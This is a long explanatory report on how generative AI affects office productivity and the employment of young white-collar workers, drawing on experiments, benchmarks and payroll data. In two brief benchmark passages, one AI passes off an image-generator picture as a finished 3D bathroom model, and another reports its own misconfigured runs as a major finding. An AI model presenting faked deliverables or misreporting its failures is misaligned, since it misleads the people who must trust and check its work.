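In Anthropic's data, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to develop their work with it over several turns, and less likely to give it an instruction and leave it to do the work. Anthropic had earlier suggested that people might delegate more, not less, as they got used to the software. The longer-standing users' conversations also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points, or 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task. These users may have learned how to get better results, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, and so be missing from the data.

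People also stay involved when the work is valuable. In conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations, Claude wrote about a third more per turn, and users took about 50 percent more turns. Anthropic interprets this as closer to augmentation than displacement. That seems right for the person using Claude, but we can learn little from these conversations about colleagues whose share of the work has shrunk.

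### What people achieve with AI's help

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and delicate emails, and gave a randomly chosen half access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 40 percent less time, and evaluators rated their work 18 percent higher. The weaker writers gained most, as the weaker support workers did with their AI assistants.

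Most participants in the experiment who used ChatGPT handed in its first draft with little or no editing. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and say it suggests automation more than learning. For many participants, the software did nearly the whole task, even though giving workers a tool looks like augmentation.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One set of 18 tasks involved inventing and marketing a new shoe. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more of these tasks, worked 25 percent faster, and produced results that evaluators rated about 40 percent higher. The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong, because the spreadsheet seemed to support one answer while the interview notes supported another. About 84 percent of the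 consultants without AI solved it, compared with about 65 percent of those with AI.

The title refers to the uneven edge of what AI can do. AI can be good at one task and bad at another that seems equally hard to a person. Current models could probably solve the case that GPT-4 failed to solve, so the figures reflect what AI could do in 2023. Users can still be misled wherever a model is weak and its answer sounds convincing, because they have no obvious reason to doubt it.

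In a review, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that generative AI usually raised productivity by 20 to 60 percent in controlled experiments and by 15 to 30 percent in field experiments at workplaces. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Few jobs consist only of such tasks, which is one reason to expect smaller gains in an ordinary working week.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent. The teams made 11,024 adverts, and people working with AI made 50 percent more each than those working with another person. Independent raters preferred the text from the human-AI teams but the images from the all-human teams, so AI's abilities were uneven here too.

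The 50 percent gain is per person, not per team. If each person in a human pair made four adverts, the pair would make eight, and one person working with AI would make six. The AI would therefore add two adverts, half as many as a second person, but the company would need a third fewer people to make the same number of adverts.

Ju and Aral also ran the adverts on the social network X, where people saw them about five million times. Better text brought more clicks and longer viewing, while better images lowered the cost per click. This is stronger evidence than raters' scores, because people on X didn't know they were judging the adverts.

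The adverts that people made with AI were also more alike. People who delegated more to the AI got better text but less varied adverts, while those whose messages to it stuck to the task made more and better adverts with no loss of variety. An average quality score doesn't measure variety. One advertiser may not mind that its adverts resemble each other, but if all its competitors use similar software, it becomes harder to stand out.

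### When AI does the work alone

In an experiment like Ju and Aral's, a person can fix a bad draft. To find out whether AI could replace that person, researchers have to give it the whole task and judge the result.

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers the widest range of work. OpenAI chose 44 occupations with mostly digital work from the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. In one, an account manager prepares a price quote for medical equipment, and in another, a service worker at a government agency answers a question about a retirement savings plan. The AI gets one set of instructions and any files it needs, and returns finished work. Experts then compare its work with a professional's and say which is better, or call it a tie.

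In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, 74 percent, winning 60 percent of the comparisons and tying 14 percent (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). OpenAI and its competitors have since released much stronger models, so the best current model would probably do better.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, at an average price of about $600. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. A few very long projects raise the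 average to 29 hours.

The best AI passed 2.5 percent of these projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase came from a better set-up, which gave the AI more software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI to criticise its work before delivery. Anthropic has released better models since.

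The third test comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It used tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing charts, planning research and writing short articles. Staff graded the results against a checklist of what they expect from an employee, and the score is the share of items met. In the October round, six models were given 11 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top average of 65 percent (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

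Epoch tested six models again in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as Epoch would expect from a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's did not improve.

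The result of zero passes may understate what AI can do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and that staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes a task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready.

The table adds one more test from Brand and Burnham's comparison, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

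| Test | The work | How the result is judged | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, about 7 hours each | Experts compare it with a professional's work | 74% at least as good (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks, about 2 hours each | An AI checks it against a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, about 29 hours each | People compare it with the freelancer's work | 15.8% at least as good (July 2026) |
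| Epoch AI | Tasks from its own staff's work | Staff apply their checklist for employees | 82% of the checklist, no task passed (November 2026) |

### Why the scores are so far apart

Task length doesn't seem to explain why AI does best in GDPval and much worse on the long freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two-hour tasks in APEX-Agents were harder for AI than GDPval's seven-hour ones. Within the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything it rose slightly. AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it fails at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

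How clearly the task is specified seems to matter more. GDPval gives the AI only the files it needs. APEX-Agents mixes them with duplicates, half-finished projects and papers about other clients, as on a real company's computers. Its designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the extra files may not explain the whole difference. At Epoch, AI did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work that required judgment. Hong and colleagues describe a chart that Fable 5.1 designed after seeing many examples of Epoch's style. It was so crowded that its point was unclear, while a human designer's version was clean and simple.

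AI's performance also depends on the kind of output. Most GDPval tasks end in a text, a spreadsheet or a slide deck, whereas most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require images, video, sound or 3D models. Ju and Aral's adverts also showed AI's weakness with images. In one freelance project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and deliver a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D file was crude and misshapen.

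The tests also define success differently. GDPval asks whether an expert would choose the AI's work over a professional's, and the winner may still contain a mistake that a client wouldn't accept. Epoch's checklist sets an absolute standard, and one missed item can sink the whole task. Suppose a task has ten items and the AI gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of getting everything right is:

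chance of passing = (chance per item)^10

| Chance per item | Chance of getting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An AI that improves from 65 to 82 percent on each of ten items has made a lot of progress, but its work still almost always needs fixing. Another gain of the same size would bring it close to passing all ten nearly every time. Similarly, an AI may succeed once at a customer service task without succeeding on every repeated attempt, though here the ten items all belong to the same piece of work.

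The items in Epoch's tasks aren't really independent, though, and they aren't equally hard. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22 percent of its runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models. If the last items on the checklist are the hardest, getting from 82 to 100 percent will take longer than calculated.

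Even the ranking of models depends on the work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, while Epoch had it well behind Claude Fable 5.2. Kan and colleagues object to GDPval's choice of occupations by economic size. They think a test should cover the fields where the strongest models will matter most, because many ordinary tasks already don't justify the price of one. GDPval's approach is better for estimating how much of the economy AI could affect, while theirs is better for tracking the best models.

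Even a score of 100 percent on these tests would not mean that a profession had disappeared. Brand and Burnham point out that in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the AI gets a single prompt, works alone and hands in its result. A professional usually has to find out what the client wants, ask questions, and change the plan after the first draft. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change jobs as coding tools have changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

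### When checking takes as long as doing

An AI that fails most of the time can still be useful if people can quickly tell when it has failed. Suppose a task takes a worker T hours. The worker first lets the AI try, which costs c hours of writing instructions and checking the result, and does the whole task alone if the result is no good. With a probability p that the result is acceptable, the average time is:

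time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

A worker who tries AI first, and does the task alone if it fails, saves time on average when the AI's chance of success is greater than the time spent explaining the task and checking the result, divided by the time the task takes without AI. For a seven-hour task that takes one hour to explain and check, an AI that succeeds 15 percent of the time is barely worth trying. At 74 percent, the task takes 2.8 hours on average instead of seven. If explaining and checking takes three hours, the AI has to succeed at least 43 percent of the time.

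The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the worker catches every failure. The first assumption makes AI look less useful than it is, since a worker can often repair a draft that meets 82 percent of a checklist. The second makes AI look more useful than it is, because a missed mistake can do more harm than the saved time is worth.

The AI's price also matters. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5. If every project reached the cap, each acceptable result would cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), more than the average of $600 that clients paid a freelancer. The client would also have to pick out the acceptable results.

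Software can't yet do that sorting reliably. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI to judge the freelance projects, the AI ranked the models in roughly the right order but passed more than twice as many projects by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as human judges did. To spot the fake bathroom picture, a judge had to open the 3D file and inspect it, which requires the same skills that AI lacks to do the work.

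Checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The agents work about six hours for every hour an employee works, and staff write more code, close more sales and process more contracts than before. But *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even employees without technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many of them now build tools to monitor the agents instead. Anthropic uses AI far more than most companies, so other companies may face the same problem later. Anthropic also sells the agents, so it has a reason to present the results favourably.

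Companies that only add AI to existing jobs may therefore get less out of it. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI.

### Why support work is easier to hand over

Support work has much less of this checking problem because chats are short, many customers ask the same thing, and a company can see from its records whether a refund went out or a customer came back. Nobody can check a market analysis that way, and its mistakes may not show for months, if at all.

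AI's failures are much easier to manage when it does many similar tasks. Suppose an AI agent fails 2 percent of the time. A company that reviews 500 chats in a day will find about ten failures, and can look for a pattern and send similar cases to a person. At the same rate, a firm that asks AI for twelve market reports a year would need about 40 years to see ten failures. It can't tell from the average failure rate which reports to trust, so someone has to read each one.

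High volume also justifies building a system for one kind of task, as T-Tech did for its support chats. Few companies would build one for a report they need once a year, so office workers mostly use general-purpose software and supply the context themselves.

Support work is not easy for AI to do, even though it is easy to check. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* compares AI models on business workflows in six areas. Zapier sells automation software, but it has no obvious reason to make one area look harder than another. The best model scored 46 percent on support, 59 percent on sales, 65 percent on finance, and 68 percent on both marketing and operations. Only human resources was lower than support, at 43 percent.

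Companies can hand over whole support conversations to AI sooner than whole reports, but they have to choose the conversations more carefully because an AI agent's mistakes reach the customer at once. In other office work, a worker can correct the AI's draft before using it, so a company can use AI on almost any task, including many that it does badly, as long as someone who knows the subject has time to read the result.

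## Is AI reducing office employment, and for whom?

If AI writes the first draft and an experienced employee checks it, a firm may have less work for beginners. American payroll records are consistent with this. Since ChatGPT appeared, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the others. This pattern does not appear among older workers, and total employment has risen. Economists disagree about how far the pattern extends beyond the firms in those records and how much of it AI caused.

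### Counting jobs with payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks monthly employment by age and occupation until June 2026, using a sample of payroll records from ADP. ADP is the largest payroll company in the United States and processes pay for firms that together employ more than 26 million people. All three researchers work at Stanford, and Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the study of the software firm's AI assistant.

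The sample covers only full-time workers under 70 at firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021. It includes between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, enough to follow small groups such as young workers in one occupation. National surveys include too few people from such groups to count them reliably.

ADP has no job title for about 30 percent of workers. The researchers filled these gaps where they could, using the same person's title from another month. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 12 percent with the gaps filled and 8 percent without.

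To rank occupations by AI exposure, they used ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 rated each task in the US government's descriptions of occupations, and people rated tasks too as a check. A task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without making the result worse. It counts half if this would require extra software built around the model. An occupation's score is:

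exposure = share of tasks the model alone could speed up + ½ × share that would also need extra software

Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks. If a model alone could halve the time for four of them, and could do so for another four with extra software, the score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The researchers then sorted the occupations into fifths by exposure. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and bank tellers. It also includes chief executives, though few of them are likely to be replaced by software soon. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, plumbers and home health aides.

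The result doesn't depend much on this score. The researchers repeated the analysis with five other measures of exposure, including one that uses people's conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. With each measure, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth had fallen by 10 to 13 percent.

### Where the 19 percent comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers that each group had at the start, the exposed occupations now have 89 and the others 110:

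89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed occupations. The actual fall was smaller, because nearly half of the gap comes from growth in those less exposed occupations. That growth could have causes other than AI. For example, the number of young home health aides is growing, and an ageing population needs more of them.

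By the same calculation, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported 13 and then 16 percent, but those figures came from a different method, which adjusts for changes at each firm, so 13, 16 and 19 percent can't be read as a trend.

The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

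### Customer service workers by age

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, updates these figures every month. In its October 2026 update, the number of customer service workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen noticeably since ChatGPT's release, and so had the number aged 26 to 30, while every older group had grown. Among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to AI, employment trends differed little by age.

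The decline in customer service employment extends to workers over 25, perhaps because the job requires little formal education. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an employment gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI for workers up to age 30. They suggest that experience protects workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

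The growth among older customer service workers is harder to reconcile with the national count, which fell by 4.8 percent in a year. Some of the difference probably comes from the payroll sample, which leaves out part-time workers and any firm that closed, such as a call centre that lost its clients. Total employment in the sample grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1 percent for the whole country. The payroll data are therefore better for comparing age groups than for judging whether an occupation is growing.

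About 65 percent of women in the sample work in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with about 51 percent of men. In the most exposed fifth, employment has shrunk since ChatGPT's release by 4.5 percent a year for women aged 22 to 25 and by 2.5 percent a year for men of the same age. But young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's in the least exposed fifth, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks most of the AI-related difference comes from which occupations women work in.

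### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

A group of workers can shrink because more people leave or because fewer are hired. The Stanford researchers measured both and found that young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, with a drop at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. But a gap in hiring opened after 2022 between young people in more and less exposed occupations.

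This matches what service managers told Gartner about hiring freezes. If AI is the cause, it counts as displacement.

The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to take over tasks. The researchers compared occupations by the shares of Claude conversations that Anthropic's data class as automation and as augmentation. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the automation share. The gap shrank to about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and mostly faded for older workers. Augmentation had no clear link with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

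The researchers call this their most direct evidence about how AI might affect employment. But occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude may also differ in other ways, such as more routine work that a firm could send abroad.

Base salaries grew at similar rates in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and starting pay for young people showed no clear relationship with exposure. Employers may be slow to change wages, or AI's effects on pay may cancel out, as they could if it removes both easy and expert tasks from a job. The data exclude bonuses, overtime and commissions, so they may miss some changes in pay.

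### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that higher interest rates explain the pattern better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, but their point about timing is strong. In a set of 238 million online job adverts, vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November, and then dropped sharply.

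According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, almost half of the job losses among young software engineers and customer service workers in the version of the Stanford study they examined had already happened by June 2023. Companies could hardly have replaced these workers with AI by then, because OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's model to other companies' software only in March 2023 and didn't launch a version of ChatGPT with corporate data protection until that August.

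The US central bank began its fastest series of interest rate rises in forty years in March 2022, just as the job adverts peaked. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that 38 percent of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with under 2 percent of workers in the least exposed. These industries are sensitive to the cost of capital.

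A general hiring freeze would shrink the youngest age group most. If an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody and dismisses nobody for a year, the number aged 22 to 25 falls by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them. The number aged 26 to 30 stays the same, because the workers who turn 26 replace those who turn 31.

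So a fall in employment among the young doesn't show that firms have singled out junior work for automation. In the job adverts, vacancies for junior and senior staff fell roughly in parallel. But a hiring freeze caused by AI would shrink the youngest group in the same way, so the example explains who suffers from a freeze, and other evidence is needed to identify the cause.

The weaker part of the Stanford researchers' reply on interest rates is a statistical adjustment for how sensitive each occupation is to those rates. The adjustment leaves the gap for young workers almost unchanged, but its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. The researchers concede that it may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

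The shortfall kept growing after interest rates peaked and began to fall, which is the strong part of the argument. Iscenko and Curto Millet's job advert data end in August 2025, when the shortfall was around 15 percent, so the data can't explain its growth to 19 percent since then.

Exposed occupations had also been diverging from others before ChatGPT. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, as offices kept working through the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. This relative employment then fell by about 30 points. Roughly 13 points of the fall erased the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. If the decline had only been a return to normal, it should have stopped in late 2022.

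The two sides have moved closer. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that, in the February 2026 version with the broadest adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that factors other than AI probably caused the earlier decline. It accepts much of what Iscenko and Curto Millet say about 2022 and 2023, and most of the dispute is now about the years since.

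In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) used government records that link employers with their employees, and grouped jobs by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, adjusted employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment.

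These records are more representative than ADP's, which makes it less likely that the Stanford result is a quirk of one company's clients. But grouping jobs by industry is an imprecise way to measure exposure, because a bank employs security guards as well as analysts. The fall in hiring in *You're (not) Hired* also began immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to explain by automation for the reasons Iscenko and Curto Millet give. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) notes that some of the trends may have started earlier, based on Tucker's adjusted figures.

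### Education and remote work

Education mattered most among the factors the Stanford researchers adjusted for. The next table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25 in firms that ADP had served since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
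| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (could be chance) |

The adjustment could shrink the gap for two reasons. Schools and universities taught badly during the pandemic, so employers may think less of recent graduates and hire fewer of them regardless of AI. In that case, the adjustment removes an effect unrelated to AI, and the smaller figure is better. But AI may be best at the kind of work a degree prepares people for. The adjustment would then remove part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the figures with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

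Even among occupations where few workers have degrees, employment of young people fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed, so education can't easily explain all of the difference.

Remote work could also explain the falling share of juniors among new hires in AI-exposed jobs, according to research by Lambert and Schindler that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job.

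The Stanford researchers repeated that analysis as closely as they could with ADP's data, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. They also found a gap among jobs that people can't do from home. Lambert and Schindler instead used job adverts and profiles from professional networking sites, and nobody has yet worked out which source is more accurate. AI and remote work may both be reducing junior hiring, and companies that took up remote work have been more likely to adopt generative AI later.

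### A weaker pattern in national surveys

The 19 percent probably overstates the gap for the country as a whole. In the ADP sample, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, the relative fall over the same period was 2.2 points, and the true change could be zero.

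The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey. In education, health care and public administration, however, exposed occupations fell behind by 7 points in ADP's data but pulled ahead by 25 in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers explain part of this difference, but the gap in the survey is still only 4.7 points without the weights.

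ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Some young workers may also have gone to new, small companies that the sample excludes. The Stanford researchers say the size of the gap appears to be specific to their sample and warn against applying it to the whole economy. They present their results as early signs, not as an estimate of what AI has caused. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they don't regard their own paper, or any single study, as definitive.

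Brynjolfsson was more combative in a Fortune interview, *‘It’s not going away’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), but he still left the cause open: "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

The evidence that fewer young workers hold AI-exposed jobs is fairly good for white-collar industries but much weaker for the economy as a whole.

### Do firms that use AI hire fewer beginners?

If AI caused the decline, employment should have fallen more at firms that use AI. The Stanford researchers can't check this directly because ADP hides the firms' names. They found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where people use it little. This is only weak evidence that AI is the cause, because states with heavy AI use probably also have more technology firms and more remote work.

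Danish records allow a better test. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of each person's monthly pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, clerical work and software development. The study compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

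Users earned 4 to 9 percent more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. Two years after its release, the effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. This held even for people who used a chatbot every day or said it saved them more than an hour a day. Most users, 85 percent, said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Some had new work, such as checking AI's output or, for teachers, detecting homework that a chatbot had written.

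Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has also fallen in Denmark, but no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. The workplaces that encouraged it hired and lost about as many people as the others did, including people early in their careers.

This is the best evidence against AI as the cause of the decline, at least until the end of 2024, when the records stop. But it compares employers by whether they encourage staff to use chatbots, which resembles giving support workers an AI assistant. A company that put an AI agent on its website but never mentioned chatbots to its staff would count as not having adopted chatbots.

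The comparison would also miss a change that affected every employer equally. If companies expect AI to do junior work soon, they may all hire fewer beginners now, even the companies that don't yet use it. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this problem but think such effects are small, partly because almost nobody who didn't use chatbots reported an effect on their earnings. That is reassuring about people who already had jobs, but the survey didn't include people whom nobody hired.

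By contrast, research on American résumés and job adverts, summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. Firms also removed tasks that AI can do from their adverts for junior jobs. Firms counted as adopters if their adverts asked for generative AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this measure captures ordinary use of chatbots. It may instead identify companies that are building AI into their operations, where junior jobs could disappear first.

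Employment at firms that bought AI for business use rose by 10 percent in the following two years, and the firms that spent the most per employee drove the growth, according to *What is really happening to jobs*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The data come from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses and can see which of its clients pay for AI. AI may have helped these firms expand, or firms that were already expanding may have had more money to spend on it. Ramp's clients also include an unusually large share of technology firms. And if a growing firm takes customers from a competitor, the 10 percent figure doesn't count the jobs lost at the competitor.

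Results also differ between countries. In France, as in the American payroll data, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Young Canadians also found it harder to get hired in occupations with little exposure to AI, which a weak economy explains better than AI does.

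### How total employment can hold up

The shortfall in jobs for young workers is small compared with the workforce. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample had 4.6 million workers in November 2022, of whom about 340,000 (7.4 percent) were aged 22 to 25. About 194,000 of these young workers (57 percent) were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. An 11 percent fall in employment in this group is a loss of about 21,000 jobs. If the group's employment had instead grown by 10 percent, as it did in the other occupations, there would be about 41,000 more jobs than there are.

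These 41,000 jobs, spread over three and a half years, equal 0.9 percent of the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent over the same period. A serious problem for one group can therefore have almost no visible effect on the total. The figures are approximate because the lab and the study use slightly different versions of the sample.

Unemployment figures can also miss the problem. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, according to SIEPR. But official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who wanted to be an accountant and never found a job doesn't raise the unemployment rate for accountants. Unemployment among recent graduates rose by 1.6 points over three years, to 5.6 percent in early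 2026.

AI may not be the reason for graduates' difficulties. Hiring and departures have both been low across the American economy since 2022. When few people leave their jobs, companies have few posts to fill, which affects people looking for a first job much more than those who already have one. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute considers this low rate of hiring a major cause of young graduates' weak job market, and notes that high-tech industries haven't had large job losses from AI.

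Even when firms cut junior jobs because of AI, they can do it just by not replacing workers who leave, as many support departments have done. Thousands of such decisions would produce the pattern in ADP's records.

### What a lost first job may cost later

Junior office work often consists of tasks that a senior colleague can check, such as summarising documents or preparing figures. These tasks are useful to the firm and teach the beginner the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish between codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and working with others. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge.

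AI could be the reason for this, because it learns from written material and doesn't have the same access to knowledge people never write down. The evidence is only suggestive, since the link between codified knowledge and young people's jobs is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for education.

If firms need tacit knowledge but stop offering the jobs that teach it, they will eventually run short of experienced people. An individual firm has little reason to worry about this, because it can save the cost of training beginners and hire people trained elsewhere, but that works only until most firms do the same. The people who can judge an AI's market report, or take over from an AI agent when a customer is angry, mostly learned to do so in jobs that AI can now partly do.

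AI may also help beginners learn the job faster, as the assistant did for new support workers at the software firm. If beginners become useful much sooner, hiring them should be more attractive. But firms could also need fewer junior posts to train the same number of experienced workers, and only beginners who get hired benefit from the faster learning.

Payroll data will show whether young people who missed a first job in the occupations most exposed to AI get into them later. Today's 22- to 25-year-olds will be in their late twenties by 2030. Employment growth for 26- to 30-year-olds is now only 5 to 7 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, compared with 18 or 19 points lower for 22- to 25-year-olds. If those who missed a first job never enter these occupations, the gap for the older group should grow towards 18 points as they reach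 that age. If it stays small, many of them will have found jobs in these occupations later.

In the Danish records, chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially IT support and, less clearly, office work. Those who moved tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may supply some of the expertise that newcomers lack. They saw little of this in customer support, where employers usually decide which software people use. The earnings comparison covers only people who had a job in both November 2022 and December 2024, so it can't show whether chatbots help someone get a first job.
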